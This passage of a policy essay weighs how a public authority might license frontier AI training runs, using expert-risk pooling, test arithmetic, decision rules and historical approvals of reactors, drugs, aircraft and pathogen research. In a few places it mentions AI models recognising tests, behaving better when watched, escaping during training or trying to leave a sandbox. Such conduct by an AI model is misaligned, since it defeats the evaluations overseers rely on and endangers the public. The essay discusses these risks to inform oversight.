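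Arithmetic averaging also faces a more theoretical objection. Ideally, a pooled estimate would match what a rational person would believe after treating each expert's opinion as evidence. *Support for Geometric Pooling* describes a proof that, when the experts start from the same beliefs, a weighted arithmetic mean cannot do this except in trivial cases. Researchers have not found the same obstacle for geometric pooling.

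The main argument for the arithmetic mean is that the authority may not know which expert understands the situation. If each is equally likely to be right, the risk is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent, so the overall chance of disaster is about 5 per cent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* favours the arithmetic mean in a milder case, in which one expert says 1 per cent and another says 10 per cent. The arithmetic mean is 5.5 per cent, while the geometric method gives about 3.2 per cent, which the essay calls a bad answer.

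The geometric mean also lets an overconfident expert outweigh the rest. If the optimist said one in a trillion, the pooled risk would be about one in 3 million, even though her colleague still expected disaster one time in ten. As with the Large Hadron Collider, the argument behind such a low estimate may be wrong. The arithmetic mean therefore seems the safer default for frontier training, where experts mostly disagree about how the danger works.

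No formula that combines only the experts' probabilities can always give the right answer. Suppose exactly one of three programs is leaking data. One engineer has checked the first program and another has checked the second, and neither found a leak. Each now thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the third program is leaking, so any average of their estimates is also 50 per cent. If they shared their findings, they would know it was the third. An authority should therefore make its experts exchange reasons before it combines their estimates.

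The choice of pooling method does not always affect the licensing decision. At a 5 per cent risk, approval is worthwhile if a disaster would be less than about 19 times as bad as success would be good. At a 0.33 per cent risk, the limit is about 300 times. The two methods therefore lead to different decisions only when the ratio is between about 19 and 300.

### How far apart the experts are

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe do vary this much, though partly because researchers ask different questions. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, released its latest results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean estimate was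 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

The median had been only 5 per cent in 2023, when the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In that study, people about to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question, but people who worry about AI are presumably more likely to attend such an event. The AI Impacts survey could also have a selection problem, since only about 10 per cent of the researchers contacted replied. It probably includes too few people from frontier companies, and its respondents answered in December 2024, before the current models existed.

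In May and June 2026, a panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10 per cent of the world's people die within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 per cent if progress is rapid.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts in three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. They gave a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, assuming nobody adds new safeguards. This figure is high partly because a loss of more than $100 billion could count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

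Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

| Who | What counts as a disaster | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents (Portfolio) | Extinction or similarly permanent loss of power | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
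| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2030 | Median 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| The same panel | The same | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Evan Hubinger (Los Angeles Times) | Extinction | About 2036 | Over 10% |

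An authority should treat these estimates as a record of what experts believe. Saeri and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for their figure, but this measures only the uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, and the panel could be wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade is not unreasonable, but he also says that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

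These figures also do not give the risk of a particular training run, which is what the authority has to judge. For example, if a total risk of 10 per cent were spread evenly over 50 independent runs, each run would carry a risk of about 0.2 per cent, well under a 1 per cent threshold.

### What another test is worth

Dogwood's authority may be able to refine the 5 per cent risk estimate by testing the model. Imagine 1,000 applications like Dogwood's. Fifty of the proposed runs are dangerous, meaning they will end in disaster if they go ahead, and the other 950 are safe. A test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones.

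Ten dangerous runs and 855 safe ones pass the test. The risk among those that pass is 10 in 865, or about 1.2 per cent, which is still too high. If the authority gives these runs a second, independent test, two dangerous runs and about 770 safe ones pass. The risk is now about 0.26 per cent, so the authority can approve the runs that passed both tests.

With B = 1 and L = 100, approving all 1,000 runs at the start is worth 950 − 5,000 = −4,050, and refusing them all is worth 0. Testing each run twice and approving only those that pass both times is worth 770 − 200 = 570, or 0.57 per application, although it stops about 180 safe runs. Testing would still be better than refusing them all even if delay destroyed 70 per cent of each run's benefit.

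Failing a test changes the estimate much more than passing one does. Of the 135 runs that fail the first test, 40 (about 30 per cent) are dangerous. A run that fails once would then have to pass three independent tests in a row to get back under the threshold.

The second test reduces the risk only if it catches dangerous runs that the first missed. If both tests have the same blind spot, the ten dangerous runs that passed the first also pass the second. The risk among the remaining runs is then about 1.3 per cent, slightly higher than after one test, because the second test has removed only safe runs. This could happen with a model that can recognise tests.

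This is the argument for a hold point after a small first step, since the tests cannot be run without a model. The step produces little of the benefit, but it gives the authority an option worth 0.57. If the step goes wrong, the loss is still 100, so the authority should permit it only if the probability of that happening is below 0.57 ÷ 100.57, or about 0.57 per cent.

Drug regulators work in a similar way. As Carpenter and Ezell describe, companies first test a new medicine for basic toxicity in people without the disease, then test it in patients in later phases. After approval, the regulator can still demand more trials or take the drug off the market. But an early drug trial endangers only the volunteers, whereas a model that escaped during even a small step of a training run could harm everyone.

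### Rules for when nobody knows the odds

The threshold rule treats an irreversible loss as a very large value of L, so a large enough benefit can always outweigh it. The rule counts delay only as a reduction in B. It works badly at the extremes. If L includes everyone who might ever live, it could be a billion times B. The authority would then have to refuse any run with a risk above one in a billion, a standard no safety case could meet.

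A *worst-case rule* chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of approving Dogwood's run is a disaster and the worst result of refusing it is a lost benefit, the authority refuses, however unlikely the disaster is. The harm from delay hardly affects the decision. But refusing might also end in catastrophe, such as a pandemic that the new model would have helped to stop, and then the rule gives much less guidance.

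Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a milder version in 1989, in which the decision-maker keeps a range of probabilities and judges each option by its average result under the least favourable one. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of pooling methods, also covers keeping a range instead of combining the experts' views into one number. For Dogwood, the least favourable figure is 10 per cent, at which approval is worth 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so the authority refuses. The rule gives the most pessimistic expert a veto, and somebody has to decide who counts as an expert.

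The precautionary principle has weak and strong forms. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak form, under which governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, this would let an authority act before it had proof of danger, but would not require it to refuse approval. The strong form would require refusal unless the developer could show that the run is safe.

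Critics of the strong form point out that delay also causes deaths. Supporters can reply that a society that has waited too long can still change its policy.

British safety law takes another approach, requiring risks to be *as low as reasonably practicable*. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its burden is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose the authority is considering a third test for a run that has passed two, and the test would prevent an average loss of about 0.21. It would also cause losses of 0.10 from wrongly stopping safe runs and an assumed 0.15 from delay. The authority would skip the test under the threshold rule, because 0.25 is more than 0.21, but would have to run it under the British rule, because 0.25 is not grossly disproportionate to 0.21.

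British regulators also treat some risks as intolerable whatever the benefit. Their guidance sets a limit of about 1 in 10,000 a year for the chance that an industrial activity kills a given member of the public. If Dogwood's disaster would kill everybody, its risk of 0.26 per cent after two tests would be 26 times that limit. Regulators did not write this guidance for AI, but it shows how lenient a 1 per cent threshold is by the standards of ordinary industry.

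### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, argues that people underestimate the harm of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

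He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who always has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. In the threshold rule, B is then the 1,360 years a person stands to gain and L is the 40 years she stands to lose, so launching superintelligence immediately increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the threshold falls to 33 per cent.

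The argument depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch had only a 1 in 100 chance of delivering them, and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, the threshold would be about 25 per cent.

Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research progresses. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and halves every year, his basic assumptions imply a wait of about four years. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about nine years, because safety improves more slowly but still fast enough to justify waiting. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, his assumptions imply launching at once, since too many people would die during the wait.

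Researchers would probably learn fastest once they had the finished system to study. Bostrom therefore often favours moving quickly until then and pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. When he adds safety tests to his analysis, the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than set a date in advance. He notes that testing helps only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

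This is an argument for strict hold points late in development and against long delays before training. But in his main models the AI catastrophe happens at launch, so they barely cover AI systems that escape or do harm during training. He also warns that a pause could backfire. If it came too early and nothing happened, people might be less willing to pause again when it mattered. And if chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, development could leap forward when it ended.

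In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In Bostrom's model, older people have more reason than younger ones to want an early launch. Häggström, who is 58, does not want one, and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. He says in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the interests of future generations and other important factors would also affect which timeline is best overall. If extinction is bad partly because it prevents all later lives, L is far larger than 40 years per person. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an older forum post, suggests that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more.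 A company's directors could therefore rationally choose a higher risk than the public would want.

### Who should choose the numbers

Bostrom's 97 per cent and Dogwood's 1 per cent come from the same formula. They differ because they include different things in B and L, and more research into containment would not settle what belongs there. Someone has to decide how much weight to give future generations, and how much to give a sick person who wants an early cure compared with a healthy child who could wait. AI researchers have no special authority on such questions, and they also disagree. In the survey that Portfolio reports, 34 per cent would have been most optimistic if AI development went faster over the next five years, and another 34 per cent if it went slower.

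Assigning the burden of proof involves the same kind of choice. The two experts' estimates of Dogwood's risk run from 0.01 to 10 per cent, and the threshold is 1 per cent. Whichever side has the burden will fail, because Dogwood cannot prove that the risk is below the threshold and the authority cannot prove that it is above. Lawyers also distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. Since Dogwood holds nearly all the evidence, it should have to produce it whichever side has to persuade.

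Those who would rely on a legitimate authority conclude that a public body should make these choices through a public procedure. Otherwise the developer will make them, probably without saying so. With a procedure, the public body can at least put the choices in writing and give the people exposed to the danger a chance to object.

Opponents reply that a fair procedure can produce a bad decision. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if Congress counted only American lives, and most of the benefits stayed in the United States, L would fall from 100 to about 4 and the threshold would rise to 20 per cent. Foreigners would face a much greater danger because they had no vote, however good the debate in Congress. Those who insist on evidence of safety think the authority should refuse approval when nobody knows the odds.

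But always refusing approval is also a choice about the burden of proof, and it needs a defence like any other. The objection about foreigners is harder to answer. It suggests that a decision procedure should have limits, including a rule against ignoring people because they live elsewhere. A vote also cannot settle the value of p.

An authority should publish the ratio of L to B, the pooling method and the burden of proof before anyone applies, and use them for every developer. If it chose them after reading Dogwood's application, it could work backwards from the answer it wanted by raising B a little or switching to the geometric mean.

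It also has to choose the experts itself. With the arithmetic mean and a 1 per cent threshold, one expert who says 10 per cent can block a run even if nine others say 0.01 per cent, because the average is 1.009 per cent. If Dogwood could add a tenth optimist to the panel, the average would drop to 0.92 per cent and the run would go ahead.

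## How earlier approvals under uncertainty turned out

Governments have often had to approve dangerous or doubtful projects before anyone could know the outcome. Two nuclear reactors, a drug, a military aircraft and a set of virus experiments show how such approvals can go. In each case it helps to ask what was uncertain, who approved the project and by what standard, who objected, and what happened afterwards.

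### Fermi 1

In January 1956, a company led by the president of Detroit Edison applied to build a nuclear power station on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. Its reactor, later named Fermi 1, was a *fast breeder*, a type that makes more nuclear fuel than it burns. The government's experimental breeder in Idaho produced about a sixtieth of the planned power, and part of its core had melted less than six weeks earlier. Nobody knew whether a much larger reactor would stay stable as it heated up, or whether its building would contain a meltdown.

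The decision belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *Insuring Against Catastrophe* is a history of the period from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work. According to this history, the AEC's outside safety advisers wrote on 6 June 1956 that they knew of no facts showing the reactor to be unsafe, but had too little information to give assurance that it could run at that site without danger to the public. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who chaired their group on fast reactors, was about 95 per cent confident that further experiments would provide the missing information, while some of his colleagues' confidence was as low as 50 per cent.

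Brooks thought the advisers should judge the hazard as conservatively as they could and leave the AEC to decide what chance of an accident to accept. He also warned that new technologies always bring serious surprises, many of them in "matters of apparently trivial detail". He thought the best way to find them was to build a prototype first.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the AEC granted a provisional construction permit on 4 August 1956, without a public hearing. The permit required "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could operate at the site without undue risk. The AEC would make a definitive safety finding only when the company applied for a licence to operate. Three labour unions objected, and after long hearings the AEC confirmed the permit in 1959. It conceded that nobody had positively established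 that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing radioactive material.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the permit aside in *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States* (1960). It held that the AEC needed a full safety finding before construction. The company expected to spend about $44 million, and the judges thought that pressure to let a finished reactor operate "will be great and may be irresistible". They also saw no compelling reason to build the reactor where about two million people lived within 30 miles.

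The Supreme Court reversed that ruling a year later. It held that Congress had deliberately created a step-by-step procedure, and that designers might solve problems during construction that had looked insoluble beforehand. The company was building at its own risk, and the AEC could not consider that investment when deciding on the operating licence. Even then, the reactor could reach full power only in stages, each after a public hearing. Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented. He wrote that no agency "wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant,'" and that once a company had spent millions, the momentum would be on its side.

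The AEC licensed the reactor, and operators first started a chain reaction in August 1963. On 5 October 1966, while they were raising the power, a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of coolant and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down by hand, and the NRC's *Fermi* reports no abnormal release of radioactivity. The reactor restarted in 1970, and the company decided in 1972 to close it permanently.

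The zirconium came from a safety feature. Designers had worried that melted fuel might collect at the bottom of the reactor and restart the chain reaction, so they added metal guides late in the design to spread it out, with zirconium liners to protect the guides from the heat. Lochbaum (2016) says in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that two of the liners came loose, whereas the NRC mentions one plate. He was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry. He adds that during a test in August 1966 the coolant leaving some fuel elements was 40 to 47 per cent hotter than elsewhere. Workers suspected faulty sensors and moved some fuel to check, but restarted the reactor before they had an explanation.

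Brooks's warning about trivial details came true, but Douglas's is harder to assess. The AEC granted the operating licence, as he had feared, but the melting does not show that it did so to save the investment, because nobody had foreseen the loose liner and a regulator with no money at stake might have missed it too. The gradual start may have limited the damage, since the reactor was at only about 15 per cent power when the alarms sounded.

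### Kalkar

Germany began building its own fast breeder at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, after the licensing authorities granted a first partial construction permit in December 1972. The law allowed a licence only if the applicant took every necessary precaution in light of existing science and technology. A farmer whose land lay within a mile of the site sued. A regional appeals court thought parliament should set more specific criteria for such a dangerous technology, and asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the existing law was valid.

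In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law allowing nuclear power. The court held that the decision to use nuclear power was so important that only parliament could make it, and that parliament had done so by passing the law. The judges accepted that only the future would show whether breeder reactors were useful or harmful. They thought political responsibility under such uncertainty lay with parliament and the government, and that a court had no legal criteria for replacing their assessment with its own.

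The judges also accepted a residual risk. The authorities could license a plant without ruling out future damage with absolute certainty, and the executive could decide how much of this risk to accept. But the law required the best possible protection, and the worse the possible harm, the less likely it had to be, though the judges gave no figures. They defended the law's open wording, arguing that a fixed technical standard would soon be out of date and make people less safe.

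The judgment is a strong legal precedent for relying on a legitimate authority, but it also imposes continuing duties on parliament. Parliament might have to reconsider the original decision if new developments cast doubt on it, and would have to act if the dangers became probable. The judges were also reassured by the fact that Kalkar was a prototype. Building it did not commit Germany to a breeder reactor industry, and they expected no decision on that before the 1990s.

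In December 1978 Parliament reserved the right to decide whether the plant could start, and it lifted this reservation in 1982 after a commission of inquiry. Builders finished the plant in 1985. By then the party governing the state of North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power, and the state never granted the final permit. In 1990 the Constitutional Court confirmed that the federal government could instruct the state on licensing, but the project ended in March 1991 and the plant never ran.

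*Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, attributes the government's refusal to start the finished reactor to politics. The English edition, *The SNR 300 Fast Breeder* (Marth, 1994), claims to be accurate and fair, but Marth worked at the research centre where the project began, and opponents of the plant would have given safety as their reason. Since the reactor never ran, nobody learned whether it was safe enough. The case shows only that a government can refuse to start a finished plant that cost roughly seven billion marks.

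### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is a drug that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Nobody knew whether removing it would slow their decline. The manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. When more data arrived, one trial showed a small benefit at the higher dose and the other showed none.

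In November 2020, the FDA asked its advisory committee of outside experts whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021 under *accelerated approval*, a different standard that it had not put to the committee. This standard allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, but the company must then run another trial to confirm that benefit. The FDA accepted the removal of amyloid as the substitute measure, although its own statisticians had doubted that the drug worked. Three committee members resigned after the approval.

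In April 2022, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted its coverage of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm to patients in clinical trials, and few patients ever received it. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial before it could establish whether the drug benefits patients. The company said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

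Later trials gave some support to the FDA's decision to rely on amyloid. Two other drugs that remove it, lecanemab and donanemab, have since modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials. Amyloid may therefore be a better substitute measure than the critics thought in 2021, though these results do not show that aducanumab itself worked.

The approval of aducanumab also prompted a review by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, who examined 24 accelerated approvals and found concerns about three, including aducanumab's, according to the HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025). The other two were for a muscular dystrophy treatment and a drug to prevent premature birth. The FDA had recorded only 13 meetings with Biogen about aducanumab, whereas congressional investigators found at least 40, according to Becker's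 Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals*. But the review found no malfeasance or systemic failure, according to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025). The FDA agreed to keep better records of its dealings with companies but rejected a recommendation that would have sent more applications to its internal council on accelerated approval.

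The requirement to confirm the benefit later is the weakest part of the system. Craven (2022), in *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*, reports that more than a third of the applications had missed the original dates for their confirmatory trials, four of them by more than five years. Companies can meanwhile charge full price for a drug that may not work, as Caffrey (2025) also notes in *OIG Report Seeks Better Oversight, Records for FDA's Accelerated Approvals*. They therefore have little reason to hurry. Even after a confirmatory trial fails, removing a drug can take years. A large trial of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until April 2023.

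### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the British patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked into a compartment and touched a very hot air pipe.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. A team at the Ministry of Defence accepted it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The standard required the ministry to reduce every risk as far as was reasonably practicable. The government later asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to find out what had gone wrong. His *The Nimrod Review* (2009) calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

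BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", and Haddon-Cave concluded that it had deliberately not told the ministry how much work remained. The ministry's team did not check properly, and QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports. These failures stemmed from a shared assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. The safety case therefore established safety only on paper, and hardly anyone who approved it dissented.

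The Nimrod's approvers, unlike those of the reactors and the drug, could have known about the danger. Fuel pipes ran close to the hot air pipe, and an engineer who looked carefully at the compartment could have seen the problem. Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have revealed it. His criticism was that this one lost the ministry its best chance to prevent the accident, not that safety cases are useless.

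Britain retired the Nimrod fleet in 2010 and set up an independent regulator for military aviation the same year. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", but the ministry rejected the idea.

### Experiments on enhanced pathogens

Some researchers alter viruses to learn which changes would let the viruses spread among people. The results might help with vaccines and early warning, but an altered virus might also escape and start a pandemic. Nobody has a good estimate of either the benefit or the danger. The US government stopped funding certain experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014. It ended the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such experiments.

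Under the framework, the agency that planned to fund a project first decided whether the researchers could reasonably anticipate creating, transferring or using an *enhanced potential pandemic pathogen*, meaning one that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, and whose transmissibility or virulence someone had increased. If so, a review group in the department assessed the project by eight criteria. These required, for example, that the benefits justify the risks and that no safer method be equally effective. The group advised the funding agency, which made the final decision.

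By early 2023, the group had reviewed only three projects and approved at least two, both on bird flu. The framework did not cover privately funded research, and it exempted pathogens found in nature and some work on vaccines and surveillance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that the department had not explained what "reasonably anticipate" meant.

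The low number could mean that such research is rare or that funding agencies failed to refer it. The best-known dispute concerns experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped fund through EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit. The same agency decided that the experiments fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that the viruses infected people, so the outside review group never saw them. In one experiment, mice that received an altered virus became sicker than mice that received the original. NIH says that these viruses were too different from the one behind Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic.

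The department published neither its reviewers' names nor their reasons. When the two bird flu approvals became public in 2019, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby objected to both the secrecy and the experiments. In 2023, a federal advisory board recommended a broader definition. A wider policy was due to replace the framework on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to rewrite the new policy.

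The reviewed projects have had no known accidents, but this is very little evidence about the quality of the reviews. Even three safe projects would have been weak evidence, because if each project had a 63 per cent chance of an accident, all three would still be safe about 5 per cent of the time.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What nobody knew | Who approved, and by what standard | Who objected | What followed |
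|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 1 | Whether a large breeder would be stable and its building could contain a meltdown | The AEC, on "reasonable assurance" about the general type, with the final finding deferred | Safety advisers who wanted more evidence, three unions, two Supreme Court justices | Partial melting in 1966, no abnormal release, closure from 1972 |
| Kalkar | The dangers of the plant and of a breeder industry | Licensing authorities, under a law requiring the best possible protection but allowing a residual risk | A neighbouring farmer; a regional court had doubts about the law | Finished in 1985, never operated |
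| Aducanumab | Whether removing amyloid helps patients | The FDA, on a substitute measure | The advisory committee and FDA statisticians | Withdrawn from sale, with its confirmatory trial unfinished |
| Nimrod XV230 | Whether fuel could meet a hot pipe, though careful engineers could have found out | The Ministry of Defence, on a safety case meant to show that risks were as low as reasonably practicable | Hardly anyone among the approvers | 14 deaths in 2006 |
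| Enhanced pathogens | The chance of an escape and the value of the results | The funding agency, advised by a review group using eight criteria | Outside scientists, after the approvals | No known accident, very few reviews |

The approvers often used standards that sounded demanding but left them a good deal of freedom. "Reasonable assurance", "reasonably likely" and "reasonably practicable" all required the approvers to use judgement, and none specified how much danger was too much. This made it hard for anyone, including the approvers, to show whether an approval had followed the rules.

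### Why staged approval creates momentum

Douglas feared that officials would be reluctant to waste a company's money. The Supreme Court answered that the AEC had no right to consider the investment. But completing a project changes the decision even for an official who disregards the investment entirely.

Suppose a reactor costs $44 million to build and would then produce benefits worth $60 million, and that officials can express the danger of running it as an average loss in dollars. Before construction, the project is worthwhile only if that loss is below $16 million. Once the reactor is finished, the $44 million has already been spent, so running it is worthwhile if the loss is below $60 million. If research during construction shows that the average loss would be $30 million, officials should let the finished reactor run, even though they should not have approved its construction had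 they known.

Early checks are therefore worth more than late ones. After a tenth of the money is spent, $39.6 million of costs remain, and the limit has risen only from $16 million to $20.4 million. This favours licences that place the first hold point near the start of a training run. It also supports the unions' demand for more evidence before construction, at least where that evidence can be gathered without building first.

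This momentum can be overcome. At Kalkar, the state withheld permission from a plant on which others had already spent billions, though the refusal followed a political change and did not come from a planned safety review. Aducanumab's momentum came instead from sales. Once the drug was on the market, the FDA could not easily have withdrawn it before the confirmatory trial finished, and the pressure to stop came mostly from an insurer that refused to pay.

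Staged approval also lets designers learn by building, an advantage the Supreme Court recognised. An authority that demands all the answers beforehand may never get them. The AEC's use of stages was sensible. If it made a mistake, it was to start with a large reactor near a city when its advisers wanted experience with something more like a prototype, and the most cautious of them wanted that prototype at a remote site.

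### What dissent and paperwork did

Recorded dissent rarely stopped an approval at the time. The AEC's advisers, the unions and the FDA's committee all lost. But the advisers' letter became the centre of a political dispute, partly because the AEC tried to keep it confidential. In 1957, Congress made the advisory committee permanent, required it to publish its reports on reactor applications, and required the AEC to hold public hearings before granting reactor permits. Two of the safeguards the Supreme Court later listed as protecting Detroit from the same reactor existed largely because of this dispute.

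Aducanumab's critics had a similar effect. The committee had voted in public, so everybody could see that the FDA had gone against its advice, and the inspector general's review followed. The reviews of pathogen experiments are harder to learn from because nobody outside knows what the reviewers disagreed about. The dissent report that OpenAI now requires before a frontier reinforcement learning run would help future investigators only if it is kept in a form they can read.

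Dissent is useful because it records, before the outcome is known, which assumptions people doubted. Investigators can then distinguish an unforeseeable accident from an ignored warning. But dissent is not reliable evidence that an approval was wrong. The unions worried about an explosion that never happened, and the critics of amyloid may turn out to have been too pessimistic.

The Nimrod shows that a project can satisfy a procedure on paper without anyone having examined the danger. Its safety case had an author, a customer and an independent adviser, as good practice recommends, but each relied on the others to have done the work. The pathogen framework had a different gap, since a reviewer could have applied all eight criteria correctly without knowing about the experiments that funding agencies did not refer. An auditor who checks whether an authority followed its rules should therefore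 also examine a sample of the projects that the rules left out.

### Why five cases cannot settle the question

People remember Fermi 1, aducanumab and the Nimrod because something went wrong or caused a scandal, so these cases do not prove that approval under uncertainty generally fails. Most approved reactors and drugs have not become famous, and the Large Hadron Collider began operating without the disaster that some people feared.

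Suppose that careful procedures lead to disaster in 1 approval out of 100, and careless ones in 5 out of 100. After 1,000 approvals of each kind, there would be 10 disasters from careful procedures and 50 from careless ones. A historian who studied only those 60 disasters would miss the 1,940 approvals that went well, so she could not tell how often either kind of procedure fails, or even whether most approvals end badly.

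HHS OIG's *Review of the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* is better evidence on this point because it covers 24 approvals. However, the reviewers deliberately included aducanumab. They had concerns about 2 of the other 23 approvals, which is evidence of the FDA's usual practice only if those 23 were typical. The reviewers also decided not to judge whether any approval was scientifically appropriate. Their findings are about records and procedure, so they cannot show how often the FDA was wrong about a drug.

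Hindsight also makes these approvals harder to judge. The hot pipe looked like an obvious danger after the Nimrod crashed, but by then investigators knew which of the many hazards in the safety case to look for. Haddon-Cave still had good evidence, such as hazards left open and reports left unread, that the work would have been poor even without the crash. The melting at Fermi 1 is much weaker evidence against the AEC, because no party to the case had raised its cause.

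It is also unclear what would have happened without the approvals. If the AEC had refused the permit, the company might have built a safer reactor later or given up on breeders. If the FDA had rejected aducanumab, patients would have lost little unless the drug worked. None of the five cases includes a similar project that went ahead under a different procedure.

### Where frontier training differs

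Reactor regulators had time to learn. Ten years passed between the permit for Fermi 1 and the accident. In that time Congress changed the law, two courts ruled, and the operators spent more than two years on tests at very low power. Frontier AI developers replace their models within months, so if a court took five years to rule on a training permit, the model would no longer be in use.

Reactors and AI models also differ in their physical limits. Fermi 1 stood inside a steel shell that could contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, more than the experts who testified thought any likely accident would produce. They could have been wrong, and one of the company's own physicists had earlier calculated that a hypothetical accident would release as much energy as five tons of TNT. But engineers could dispute the figures and strengthen the shell. Nobody can yet calculate the greatest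 harm a new AI model could do, and shutting down the original would not stop a stolen copy.

The judges in the Kalkar case were reassured that one prototype would not commit Germany to many reactors. A frontier model offers less of this reassurance, because once it exists its developer can run thousands of copies, and it may help build the next model before any parliament has decided whether that should happen. Unlike a reactor, a model may also behave better because an inspector is watching.

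Some of the momentum should be weaker in AI development, however. A breeder reactor that is not allowed to operate is worth almost nothing, but a developer that abandons a training run can use the same chips for another. A company can sometimes give up even a finished model, as OpenAI did when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after paying to train it. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and giving up a model would be much harder for a developer with no other product or with a rival a few weeks behind.

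Frontier training could also produce better evidence about approval than these five cases. Because developers start several runs a year and pause at hold points, an authority could soon collect dozens of decisions. Before each one, it could record what the developer expected the model to be capable of and how often the developer expected it to try to leave its sandbox, along with what the dissenters predicted. It could then compare these forecasts with what happened, including in the runs that caused no trouble. The comparison would be of little use for judging forecasts of catastrophes, which would be too rare to count, but within a few years the authority could see whether its experts were usually right about less serious outcomes.

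## Who could give a legitimate approval

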